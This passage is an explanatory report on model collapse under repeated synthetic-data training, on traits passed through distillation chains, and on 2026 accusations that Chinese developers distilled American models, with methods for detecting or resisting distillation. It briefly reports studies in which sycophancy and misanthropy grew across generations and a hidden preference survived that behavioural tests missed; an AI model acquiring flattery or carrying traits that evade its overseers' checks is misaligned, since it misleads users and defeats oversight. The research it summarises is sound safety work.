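The language experiment used OPT-125m, a small model from Meta, and wikitext2, a collection of Wikipedia text. Fine-tuning on the real text lowered the model's perplexity from 115 to 34. The researchers then cut the training text into blocks of 64 tokens and had the model write the next 64 tokens after each block, using beam search. They trained the next model on the resulting synthetic dataset, which was the same size as the original. They ran each version of the experiment five times.

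When later rounds used none of the original text, perplexity on real test text rose "from 20 to 28". The paper also gives a perplexity of 34 for the first model, which doesn't match that starting point, so the exact loss is unclear. When each round included a random 10% of the original text, performance fell only slightly. Given a passage about English church towers, one ninth-generation model continued with a list of jackrabbits with differently coloured tails. Later models mostly produced text that was more probable under the first model, along with a growing amount that the first model would never have produced.

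The experiment is good evidence that collapse can happen, but not of how fast it would happen in a modern system, because the model was tiny and beam search favours likely text. Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, point out that in an earlier version of the same work, perplexity rose, fell somewhat and then settled at 12.5% to 50% above the first model's.

### Adding synthetic data instead of replacing real data

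The main reply to Shumailov and colleagues is that their chains throw away most or all of the real data. In *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024) compared two kinds of chain, one that replaced the data in each round and one that kept all earlier data and added new synthetic text. They trained small models from scratch on TinyStories, 470 million tokens of simple children's stories written by GPT-3.5 and GPT-4, so even the "real" data was synthetic. The table shows the loss of a 9-million-parameter model on test stories.

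| Data for later rounds | Round 1 | Round 4 | Round 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Replaced | 1.82 | 2.39 | 2.91 |
| Replaced, but growing as fast as the accumulated data | 1.82 | 2.18 | |
| Accumulated | 1.82 | 1.74 | |
| Replaced, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 5.82 | 9.85 |
| Accumulated, sampling temperature 0.3 | 1.82 | 1.75 | |

Given the second row, the amount of data can't be the whole explanation. The small improvement with accumulation is less impressive because those models also trained for longer. In a smaller version of the experiment, three passes through the original stories alone gave a loss of 1.99, while one pass through the original stories plus three synthetic sets gave 2.28.

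Gerstgrasser and colleagues also worked out the error for linear regression, a much simpler model that fits a straight-line relationship to noisy data. If the first model's error is *c*, the error after *n* rounds is

Replaced: *c* × *n*

Accumulated: *c* × (1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … + 1/*n*²)

In round *i*, the newest batch makes up only 1/*i* of the accumulated data. Its noise shifts the fitted line by 1/*i* as much as it would alone, and so adds 1/*i*² as much squared error. If one round's noise alone adds a squared error of *c*, the total after ten rounds is 10*c* with replacement and 1.55*c* with accumulation. With accumulation, the total never exceeds (π²/6)*c*, or about 1.64*c*, no matter how many rounds there are. *Universality of the π²/6 Pathway in Avoiding Model Collapse* (2024) extends this result to other statistical models.

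### Objections to the reply

Even after the error stops growing, it can be 64% larger than the first model's. *Strong Model Collapse* (2024) argues on theoretical grounds that mixing in real data generally doesn't remove the harm unless the synthetic share shrinks towards zero, and that larger models can be harmed more when the synthetic data is very different from real data.

Part of this dispute is over how to define model collapse. Schaeffer and colleagues reviewed 28 papers and found eight definitions. One counts any increase in error relative to training on real data, while another requires the error to grow without limit. The regression result is collapse under the first of these definitions but not the second.

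*When Models Don't Collapse* (2025) proves that accumulating data across rounds can prevent collapse even as the real share of the data approaches zero, provided the model meets standard statistical assumptions and each round has enough samples. The paper also constructs examples that lack those assumptions, in which collapse happens arbitrarily fast. These examples are artificial, but nobody has shown that large language models meet the assumptions.

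Rare details can fade even when accumulating data slows the overall rise in error. Gerstgrasser and colleagues trained a chain of image models on photographs of faces. Error still rose with accumulated data, though much more slowly than with replacement. The generated faces still varied in major features such as gender, but glasses and accessories no longer seemed to appear.

Schaeffer and colleagues consider full replacement of the training data unrealistic, because companies that train on web text keep their old data and add to it. That is reasonable for the web, but a developer who trains each student only on the previous student's answers does replace all of it. The human text that the student's base model was trained on offers some protection, but it is unclear how much.

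### Synthetic text in pretraining

For *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) ran the most extensive experiments on mixing ratios. They trained over 1,000 models of up to 3 billion parameters on up to 200 billion tokens. A 7-billion-parameter model wrote the synthetic text, either by rewriting web pages or by composing new textbook chapters.

Models trained on one third rewritten pages and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same loss five to ten times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least in the larger runs. Rewritten pages alone were no better than web text. Textbooks alone were clearly worse, and a mixture with one third textbooks overtook plain web text only after about 20 billion tokens. In a finer search, the best share of rewritten text was around 30% in most cases. The best share of textbooks was often below 5%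 in small runs.

These results are evidence against the strict claim that any amount of synthetic data is harmful. According to Kang and colleagues, *Strong Model Collapse* had reported damage from as little as 1% synthetic data in a small GPT-2 model. But rewritten pages keep much of what their human authors wrote, which may be why they worked better than synthetic textbooks. The web text was also unfiltered, so rewriting may have helped partly by cleaning it up.

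A bigger teacher helped only up to a point. Pages rewritten by an 8-billion-parameter Llama model were more useful than those rewritten by a 3-billion one, but pages from a 70-billion model were no better than the 8-billion model's and sometimes worse.

Kang and colleagues tested only one round, so 30% can't be treated as a safe limit for repeated rounds. No one yet knows how much human data repeated training requires. *Preventing Model Collapse* (2026) reports that small fixed shares of real data have been insufficient, which seems at odds with the mild losses Shumailov and colleagues saw at 10%. *When AI Reviews Its Own Code* (2026) describes an earlier study of logical expressions in which the share of synthetic data was the main predictor of collapse.

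### Checking the student's output before reuse

A developer can remove many errors by checking a student's answers before training the next student on them. Suppose a student answers 60% of questions correctly, and a checker accepts 95% of the right answers and 10% of the wrong ones. Out of 100 answers, 57 right ones and 4 wrong ones pass, so the error rate in the new training data falls from 40% to about 7%. The remaining errors are the kind this checker misses, so using the same checker in every round would let them through again.

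Even a perfect checker can speed up the loss of rare cases. If a student solves 90% of 900 common questions and 5% of 100 rare ones, the checked training set contains 810 common solutions and 5 rare ones, so the rare share falls from 10% to 0.6%. The developer can prevent this by sampling more attempts at the rare questions or sending the unsolved ones to the original teacher.

Models trained on their own checked answers have had mixed results. As described earlier, two such rounds helped the smaller chemistry student considerably, but Kim and colleagues' mathematics model barely improved on new questions. A stronger model can check answers that a program can't, but its traits may then influence the student.

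### Chains that pass on skills

The scaling law that Busbridge and colleagues fitted gives a rough idea of how ability declines along a chain. The losses below are calculated from its published coefficients for students with 1 billion parameters, each trained on 20 billion tokens of web text with the previous model's probabilities as targets.

| Model | Predicted loss |
|---|---|
| Original teacher | 2.10 |
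| First student | 2.29 |
| Second student | 2.35 |
| Third student | 2.39 |
| Same model, trained without a teacher | 2.37 |

Most of the loss comes in the first step, because a weak teacher is easy to copy. But by the third generation, distillation has no advantage over ordinary training. Busbridge and colleagues didn't test chains of distillation, so these conclusions assume that a distilled teacher behaves like any other teacher with the same loss.

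Average loss may also hide which abilities disappear. *SynthSentry* (2026) describes research in which language models stayed fluent but became less factually accurate, and repeated training removed the rare end of the distribution rather than shrinking all of it evenly.

### Chains that pass on traits

A trait can last through many generations even when the students' training data contains no mention of it. In *Slow Decay and Silenced Expression*, Vo, Nguyen and colleagues (2026) fine-tuned copies of Qwen2.5-7B on 90 examples that named the owl, then used them as teachers in the number experiment described earlier. Each student became the next teacher, and each new student was a fresh copy of the original model trained only on the filtered numbers. The researchers ran three chains of ten generations each.

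The teachers mentioned owls in every answer to questions about choosing an animal. First-generation students did so in 55.6% of answers and tenth-generation students in 21.1%, while the original model never did in 300 answers. From the second generation on, each generation's rate was on average about 90% of the previous one's.

Vo and colleagues also measured how far each student's activations had shifted in the direction that owl training had moved the teachers' activations. The tenth students kept about 58% of their teachers' shift. Without Qwen's default system prompt, these students never mentioned owls, but part of the shift remained. Adding the remaining shift to the original model made it mention owls in 19% of answers, even without the prompt. A behavioural test can therefore miss a trait that is still present in a chain.

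The rates come from three favourable chains. The researchers chose two of the three teachers because most of their replies passed the filter. Among eight teachers that differed only in random seed, the share of replies that passed ranged from 1.5% to 96.5%. In another chain, the teacher answered mostly in words, so the filter left little training data and the preference disappeared.

In *Iterative Finetuning is Mostly Idempotent*, Roe, Sanderson and colleagues (2026) tested whether seven traits, including sycophancy, superstitious optimism and misanthropy, grow stronger over repeated generations. The text they used could express the trait openly. When each generation started again from the original model, traits mostly held steady or faded. Only 12 of 270 runs on generated documents showed a rise of at least 15 points on a 100-point scale from the fourth round onwards.

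Small changes to the setup could prevent these increases. Superstitious optimism grew in one setting with 24 initial examples but almost disappeared with 26, and it didn't grow in any of ten repeats with new random seeds. Where traits did grow, the writing usually became incoherent, and one model eventually replied with little but lucky emojis.

Traits grew much more reliably under direct preference optimization, which trains a model to favour one answer over another. Roe and colleagues trained each model to favour its predecessor's answers over the original model's, and kept training the same weights from round to round. The answers stayed fairly coherent, though their sentences became very short. When each round restarted from the original model, the traits mostly stopped growing. A company that keeps updating one model on user feedback is closer to the setup that kept training the same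 weights, and its users may well reward flattery.

### Choices for a developer

Keeping the original data is the best-supported precaution. *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) calls this the standard remedy and adds that relying on a few synthetic sources makes a model more fragile. *A Probabilistic Perspective on Model Collapse* (2025) lists adding new real data in every round as another option.

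Training each new student on the first teacher's output is also usually better than training it on the previous student's. This takes little extra work if the developer saved that output as text. But returning to the first teacher can bring back a trait at full strength. In the owl chains, the teacher expressed the preference almost five times as often as the tenth student. The developer should therefore audit the teacher first.

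Rare cases should be tested separately. If they make up 1% of a test and accuracy on them falls from 80% to 40%, the overall score drops by only 0.4 points, about the standard error on 10,000 questions. A separate set of 200 rare questions would make the fall obvious. The developer should write or collect these questions before the chain begins and use the same set for every generation. Scoring later models' text by the probability the first model assigns to it is a bad substitute, because Shumailov and colleagues found that collapsing models produce more of the text to which the first model assigns high probability.

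## Judging claims that one developer's model was distilled from another's

A developer who trains a student model knows which teacher the student learned from, but outsiders usually don't. In 2026, American AI companies and then the US government publicly accused Chinese developers of training on American models' output without permission. Such an accusation combines three claims: the developer obtained a model's output, trained its own model on it, and made that model more capable as a result. The public evidence is strongest for the first claim and weakest on how much more capable the models became.

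### The accusations

In a February 12, 2026 letter to a US House committee on China, OpenAI accused DeepSeek of "ongoing efforts to free-ride" on American developers' work, according to a Bloomberg report in the Taipei Times (2026). In testimony to the same committee in April, Yusuf Mahmood (2026) listed Google and xAI among the companies that had made similar accusations.

Anthropic reported on February 23 that it had counted over 16 million exchanges with Claude through about 24,000 accounts it calls fraudulent. It attributed over 150,000 exchanges to DeepSeek, 3.4 million to Moonshot and 13 million to MiniMax. It based these attributions on IP addresses, request metadata and, in some cases, other companies' observations. It says it traced DeepSeek's accounts to particular researchers and matched Moonshot's accounts to the public profiles of senior staff. When Anthropic released a new model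 during MiniMax's campaign, nearly half of MiniMax's traffic moved to it within 24 hours.

The broadest accusation came in September, when the US security agencies NSA, CISA and FBI (2026) published *China-Based Artificial Intelligence Companies Conducting Industrial-Scale Distillation Campaigns Against U.S. AI Companies*. They say DeepSeek, Moonshot, Alibaba, MiniMax, StepFun and Z.AI extracted billions of tokens over millions of requests, probably with the Chinese government's knowledge. They call distillation the core of the companies' development strategy.

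Some details in the advisory are inconsistent. The agencies say that DeepSeek distilled several models, including GPT-5, between late 2024 and mid-2025 to train R1 and V3. But OpenAI released GPT-5 in August 2025, after that period and seven months after R1. DeepSeek could have used it for later updates to its models, but not for the original R1. The list of models that Moonshot allegedly distilled includes gpt-oss-20b, an open model that anyone can run. These problems don't refute the accusation, but they are a reason not to rely on the lists to determine which model was used to train which.

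The agencies also say that Moonshot used a significant amount of data from Claude Fable 5 to train Kimi K3. Anthropic published Fable 5's system card on June 9, 2026, and Moonshot released Kimi K3 on July 16. If Moonshot had no access to Fable 5 before June 9, the data could have influenced only the last five weeks of training, which is enough time to fine-tune a model but not to build a base model.

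### The replies

Responding to the accusation about Kimi K3, China's Commerce Ministry denied that Chinese companies had distilled American models and argued that distillation is common in both countries, according to a summary by Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET), which translated the statement as *Ministry of Commerce Press Spokesperson Answers Reporter's Question*. In September, China also threatened countermeasures if the United States tried to constrain Chinese models, as Martindale (2026) reported in *US frontier AI companies warn authorities over sophisticated distillation attacks*.

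Chinese officials had been more conciliatory in private talks in July. They defended distillation as a standard technique and said they were open to acting against intellectual property theft, but made no concrete commitments. This account comes from a US official quoted in a November 2026 Reuters investigation, which The Straits Times published as *China taps US AI models to train home-grown rivals*.

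In DeepSeek's paper on R1, Guo and colleagues acknowledge that some of the web pages used to train the base model contained many answers from OpenAI's models, but say they did not include such text intentionally.

Other critics call the accusers hypocritical. Elon Musk said that Anthropic had itself stolen from human programmers, according to *Anthropic Accuses Three Chinese AI Firms of "Illegal Distillation"* (Deep News, 2026). This objection is about fairness and has no bearing on whether the distillation took place.

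American developers also distill Chinese models. Thinking Machines Lab used Alibaba's Qwen3-8B as a teacher in an experiment described earlier, and the American s1 project trained its s1.1-32B model on R1's solutions. Both teachers were open models, and the developers named them. The main difference in the Chinese companies' alleged use of Claude and GPT is that they did not have permission. Distillation is not illegal, as The Straits Times notes, but OpenAI and Anthropic restrict the use of their models' output to train competitors.

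### What an exchange count can show

Anthropic's counts measure access, and they are large compared with the training sets that have taught students to reason.

| What was counted | Number |
|---|---|
| R1 solutions used by Li, Cao and colleagues | 17,000 |
| OpenThoughts, an early version | 114,000 |
| Exchanges attributed to DeepSeek | Over 150,000 |
| Samples used for DeepSeek's own R1 students | 800,000 |
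| Exchanges attributed to Moonshot | Over 3.4 million |
| Exchanges attributed to MiniMax | Over 13 million |

Since 17,000 solutions raised a 32-billion-parameter student's AIME score by 40 points, even DeepSeek's 150,000 exchanges could have taught a model a great deal. But an exchange isn't the same as a training sample. By Anthropic's account, DeepSeek used some exchanges to have Claude grade answers and others to have it rewrite replies to politically sensitive questions, which would add little to a model's reasoning ability. MiniMax's exchanges were mostly about coding with tools, where a single task can take many steps. At a hypothetical 50 exchanges per task, its 13 million exchanges would amount to 260,000 tasks. The agencies also say MiniMax used Claude for its own software development, so some of its use may have produced no training data.

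The agencies infer from the scale and sophistication of the campaigns that distillation is the core of these companies' work, but scale alone can't establish that. A few billion tokens can matter a lot in fine-tuning, since DeepSeek trained its own student models on 4.3 billion. But Qwen3 was originally trained on more than 23 trillion tokens, judging from the conversion experiment described earlier, and a few billion tokens of reasoning can't have much effect unless the developer already has a good base model.

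Measuring the gain would require training the same base model with and without the disputed data and comparing the results, which only the accused company could do. Commentators often assert a gain without this comparison. An article in Just Security argues that China's efficiency gains clearly "did not rest on engineering alone", citing the February disclosures. Those disclosures make it likely that some companies trained on Claude's output, but they contain no estimate of how much worse the models would have been without it.

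### What developers have published about their own training

Developers' own papers are better evidence of training than traffic logs. For its investigation, Reuters reviewed more than 300 Chinese papers, patents, company disclosures and other documents. In November 2024, researchers at Shanghai Jiao Tong University described selecting about 5,000 answers from OpenAI's o1, translating them with GPT-4o mini, and training a 72-billion-parameter Qwen model on the resulting 10,750 examples. In April 2025, Alibaba researchers wrote that they had used GPT-4 and GPT-4o to generate training material in other languages for smaller Qwen models. Alibaba did not respond to Reuters' request for comment.

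These papers establish whether the training took place, and outsiders can check what the researchers report. They don't show that Alibaba's or DeepSeek's main models depended on the same methods. The government documents in the review encourage distillation as a way to make AI cheaper, but none instructs companies to distil American models.

### Similar outputs

If a company publishes nothing, an auditor can check whether its model resembles the suspected teacher. *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference* (2025) calls judgements based on similar outputs "not always reliable". Two models can resemble each other because they trained on the same web pages, learned from the same third model or both give correct answers. In Hartman and colleagues' work, the teacher and student came from different families but agreed closely on which sentences mattered before any distillation.

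Rawat, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *Reference-Based Distillation Detection in LLMs*, compare the suspect with an earlier version of itself. Suppose a model's loss is 0.8 nats per token on R1's text and 1.0 on Claude's, so that R1 looks like the teacher. If an earlier version had losses of 0.9 and 1.3, the later training reduced the loss by only 0.1 on R1's text but by 0.3 on Claude's, which makes Claude the better suspect. (These figures are invented.)

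The method was tested on 19 students whose teachers were known, with four candidate teachers for each. The table shows how often each method picked the right teacher, compared with 25% for guessing.

| Method | Llama teacher | Qwen3 teacher | gpt-oss teacher |
|---|---|---|---|
| Similar wording | 100% | 33% | 0% |
| Similar meaning | 100% | 17% | 0% |
| Student's loss on the teacher's text | 29% | 0% | 0% |
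| Change in that loss since the earlier version | 100% | 100% | 100% |

The simpler methods did worse than guessing on some teachers because they consistently favoured the wrong candidate. Some text is easy for a model to predict, regardless of its source.

The better test still shows little about capability, because it can decisively identify a student's teacher even when the training had negligible benefit. It identified the right teacher after a student had trained on only 32 examples. It also identified the teacher of a small Qwen student that had gained just 1.4 points on each of two mathematics tests.

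Deciding whether a model had any of the suspected teachers is also much harder than picking one from a list. When Rawat and colleagues removed the true teacher from the list and set their threshold without examples from that teacher, the test wrongly identified another model as the teacher in 5 of 19 cases. It worked better on real students of R1, detecting six of seven and making no false identifications when R1 was missing from the list. But they set the threshold for each of these students using other students of R1, and an auditor investigating a new teacher wouldn't have such examples.

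The results for well-known models are inconclusive. The test ranked R1 highest as a possible teacher of Alibaba's QwQ-32B. For R1, it ranked OpenAI's o1 and an earlier QwQ model near the top. For OpenAI's gpt-oss models, R1 and the earlier QwQ model came first. The researchers call their conclusion about gpt-oss highly uncertain. It has no suitable earlier version, so they compared it with the much older GPT-2 XL. The ranking also doesn't establish that OpenAI distilled Chinese models, because influence could have passed from o1 through those models or through text on the web. One of the researchers works at OpenAI, which helped to fund the study.

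A teacher's owner can get stronger evidence by watermarking the teacher's outputs in advance. A watermark makes certain tokens slightly more likely, which readers don't notice but a statistical test can detect. *TextSeal* (2026) reports that three kinds of watermark passed to students trained on solutions to at most 5,000 problems, without significantly changing how much the students learned. *Watermark Basins* (2026) tests for a watermark using only the suspected model's answers, and also reports results for models that weren't distilled from the teacher. The signal weakens if someone rewrites the solutions or keeps training the student, so a negative result doesn't rule out distillation.

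In *Poster*, Chen and Du (2026) train some models on the teacher's reasoning and others only on reference answers, then check which group the suspect model resembles. The test detected every distilled model at a 2% significance level, but the study is preliminary and used only one small teacher and one type of student. An auditor would also need to know the suspect's base model.

### Names and time lags

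A model's statement that it is Claude or ChatGPT is weak evidence that it was distilled from that model, because the web is full of conversations in which chatbots give those names, and a model trained on such pages can repeat them. Suppose, using invented figures, that 60% of models distilled from Claude sometimes claim to be Claude, and 30% of other models do too. Hearing the claim would then only double the odds that a model was distilled from Claude. The absence of such a claim is also weak evidence against distillation, since a developer can easily filter the name out of the training data or specify another name in the system prompt.

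Officials also point to how closely Chinese models follow American ones. Many of the leading open models come from the accused companies. We would expect their models to catch up within a few months of each American release if the companies distilled the new model, but also if they read the same papers, hired good engineers or bought more computing power. One US official told Reuters that Washington considers industrial-scale distillation the main reason for the narrowing gap. Two people familiar with Chinese developers' work disagreed and said engineering, algorithms, data and model design had also contributed.

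An observer who saw only R1's release date and score couldn't separate the different influences on what it learned. As a step towards R1, DeepSeek first built a model that learned to reason through reinforcement learning alone, which requires no solutions from an outside teacher. DeepSeek then also used written solutions to train R1 itself, and the base model may already have learned something from chatbot text.

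The size of the lag also depends on the tests. A White House memo of April 2026 warned that distilled models could appear to perform comparably "on select benchmarks", according to ASIS International. If so, the true gap may be wider than the difference in scores. Comparing skills separately would be more informative. Distillation should produce its largest gains soon after the teacher became available, in the skills that the accused company asked the teacher about, and smaller gains in factual recall.

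### Rewriting or hiding the reasoning

Because reasoning traces are good training material, some companies show users only a summary or no trace at all. In *Information-Preserving Reformulation of Reasoning Traces for Antidistillation*, Ding, Cui and colleagues (2025) tried to keep traces useful to readers while making them worse for training. They removed phrases such as "Hmm" and "Wait", and moved each intermediate conclusion ahead of the steps that lead to it. People can still follow a trace in this order, but a student trained on it has to write each conclusion before working through the steps.

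The table shows students' average scores on four tests of mathematics, programming and science.

| Student | Training solutions | Original traces | Rewritten traces |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen mathematics model, 1.5 billion | 17,000 | 32.4 | 25.9 |
| Qwen mathematics model, 7 billion | 17,000 | 49.9 | 42.3 |
| Qwen mathematics model, 7 billion | 114,000 | 56.1 | 43.6 |
| Qwen chat model, 7 billion | 17,000 | 46.0 | 35.8 |
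| Qwen base model, 14 billion | 17,000 | 60.8 | 49.8 |
| Qwen base model, 32 billion | 17,000 | 69.8 | 63.6 |

More data didn't make up for the damage, as the 7-billion-parameter mathematics model did worse with 114,000 rewritten solutions than with 17,000 originals. But the students still learned a lot from rewritten solutions. The largest one scored 46.9% on AIME 2024, compared with 54.2% when trained on the originals. If it started near the 16.7% that Li, Cao and colleagues measured for the chat version, its gain was about 80% of what the originals produced.

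In 31 questionnaires, most participants found the rewritten traces about as informative as the originals and clearly preferred them to summaries. The rewriting adds about 4% to the computation.

Other methods do more harm to the output users see. Hartman and colleagues delete the sentences that most influence the rest of a trace, starting with plans and expressions of doubt. The teacher's final answers stay the same, and students learn less as more sentences are deleted. But removing up to 30 sentences from each solution to a set of mathematics problems lowered a judge model's rating of the traces from 4.62 to 2.56. An older method, antidistillation sampling, alters the teacher's choice of tokens during generation. At its strongest setting, it reduced the teacher's accuracy on those problems from 54.7% to 40.2%.

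Hiding the trace completely may protect the teacher better. *DistillGuard* (2026) compared nine defences on three tests and found only one large effect. Removing reasoning traces cut the student's MATH-500 score to 46% of what it otherwise would have been. In every other case, the student kept at least 93% of its score. The teacher and student came from the same family, and the experiment assumed a copier who did not try to get around the defences. Hiding traces also makes it harder for users to check the reasoning and hampers outside auditors. When Rawat and colleagues tested R1's students using only R1's final answers, their success rate in identifying the teacher fell from 100% to zero.

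The agencies recommend altering responses only for suspected distillers, which would spare most customers. But recognising enough of the distillers' requests is difficult. *Antidistillation is Cheap* (2026) found that altering up to half of the teacher's responses had little effect on students' performance, and that the damage became pronounced only at 75% or more. Suppose 1% of requests come from distillers, and a detector flags 80% of those along with 1% of ordinary requests. Of every 10,000 requests, it would flag 80 from distillers and 99 from ordinary customers, so most of the altered responses would go to ordinary customers.

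A defence may only delay a determined copier. *Distillation Defenses Easily Break After Reinforcement Learning* (2026) trained a small Qwen student on traces altered by antidistillation sampling. When the sampling was applied at low or medium strength, the student caught up with one trained on clean traces after both underwent reinforcement learning. In *The Distillation Game* (2026), Allouah, Koyejo and colleagues found that students recovered substantially more ability when their training gave extra weight to the most useful examples. They conclude that strong distillation "remains difficult to stop", and that developers should test defences against students that adapt.
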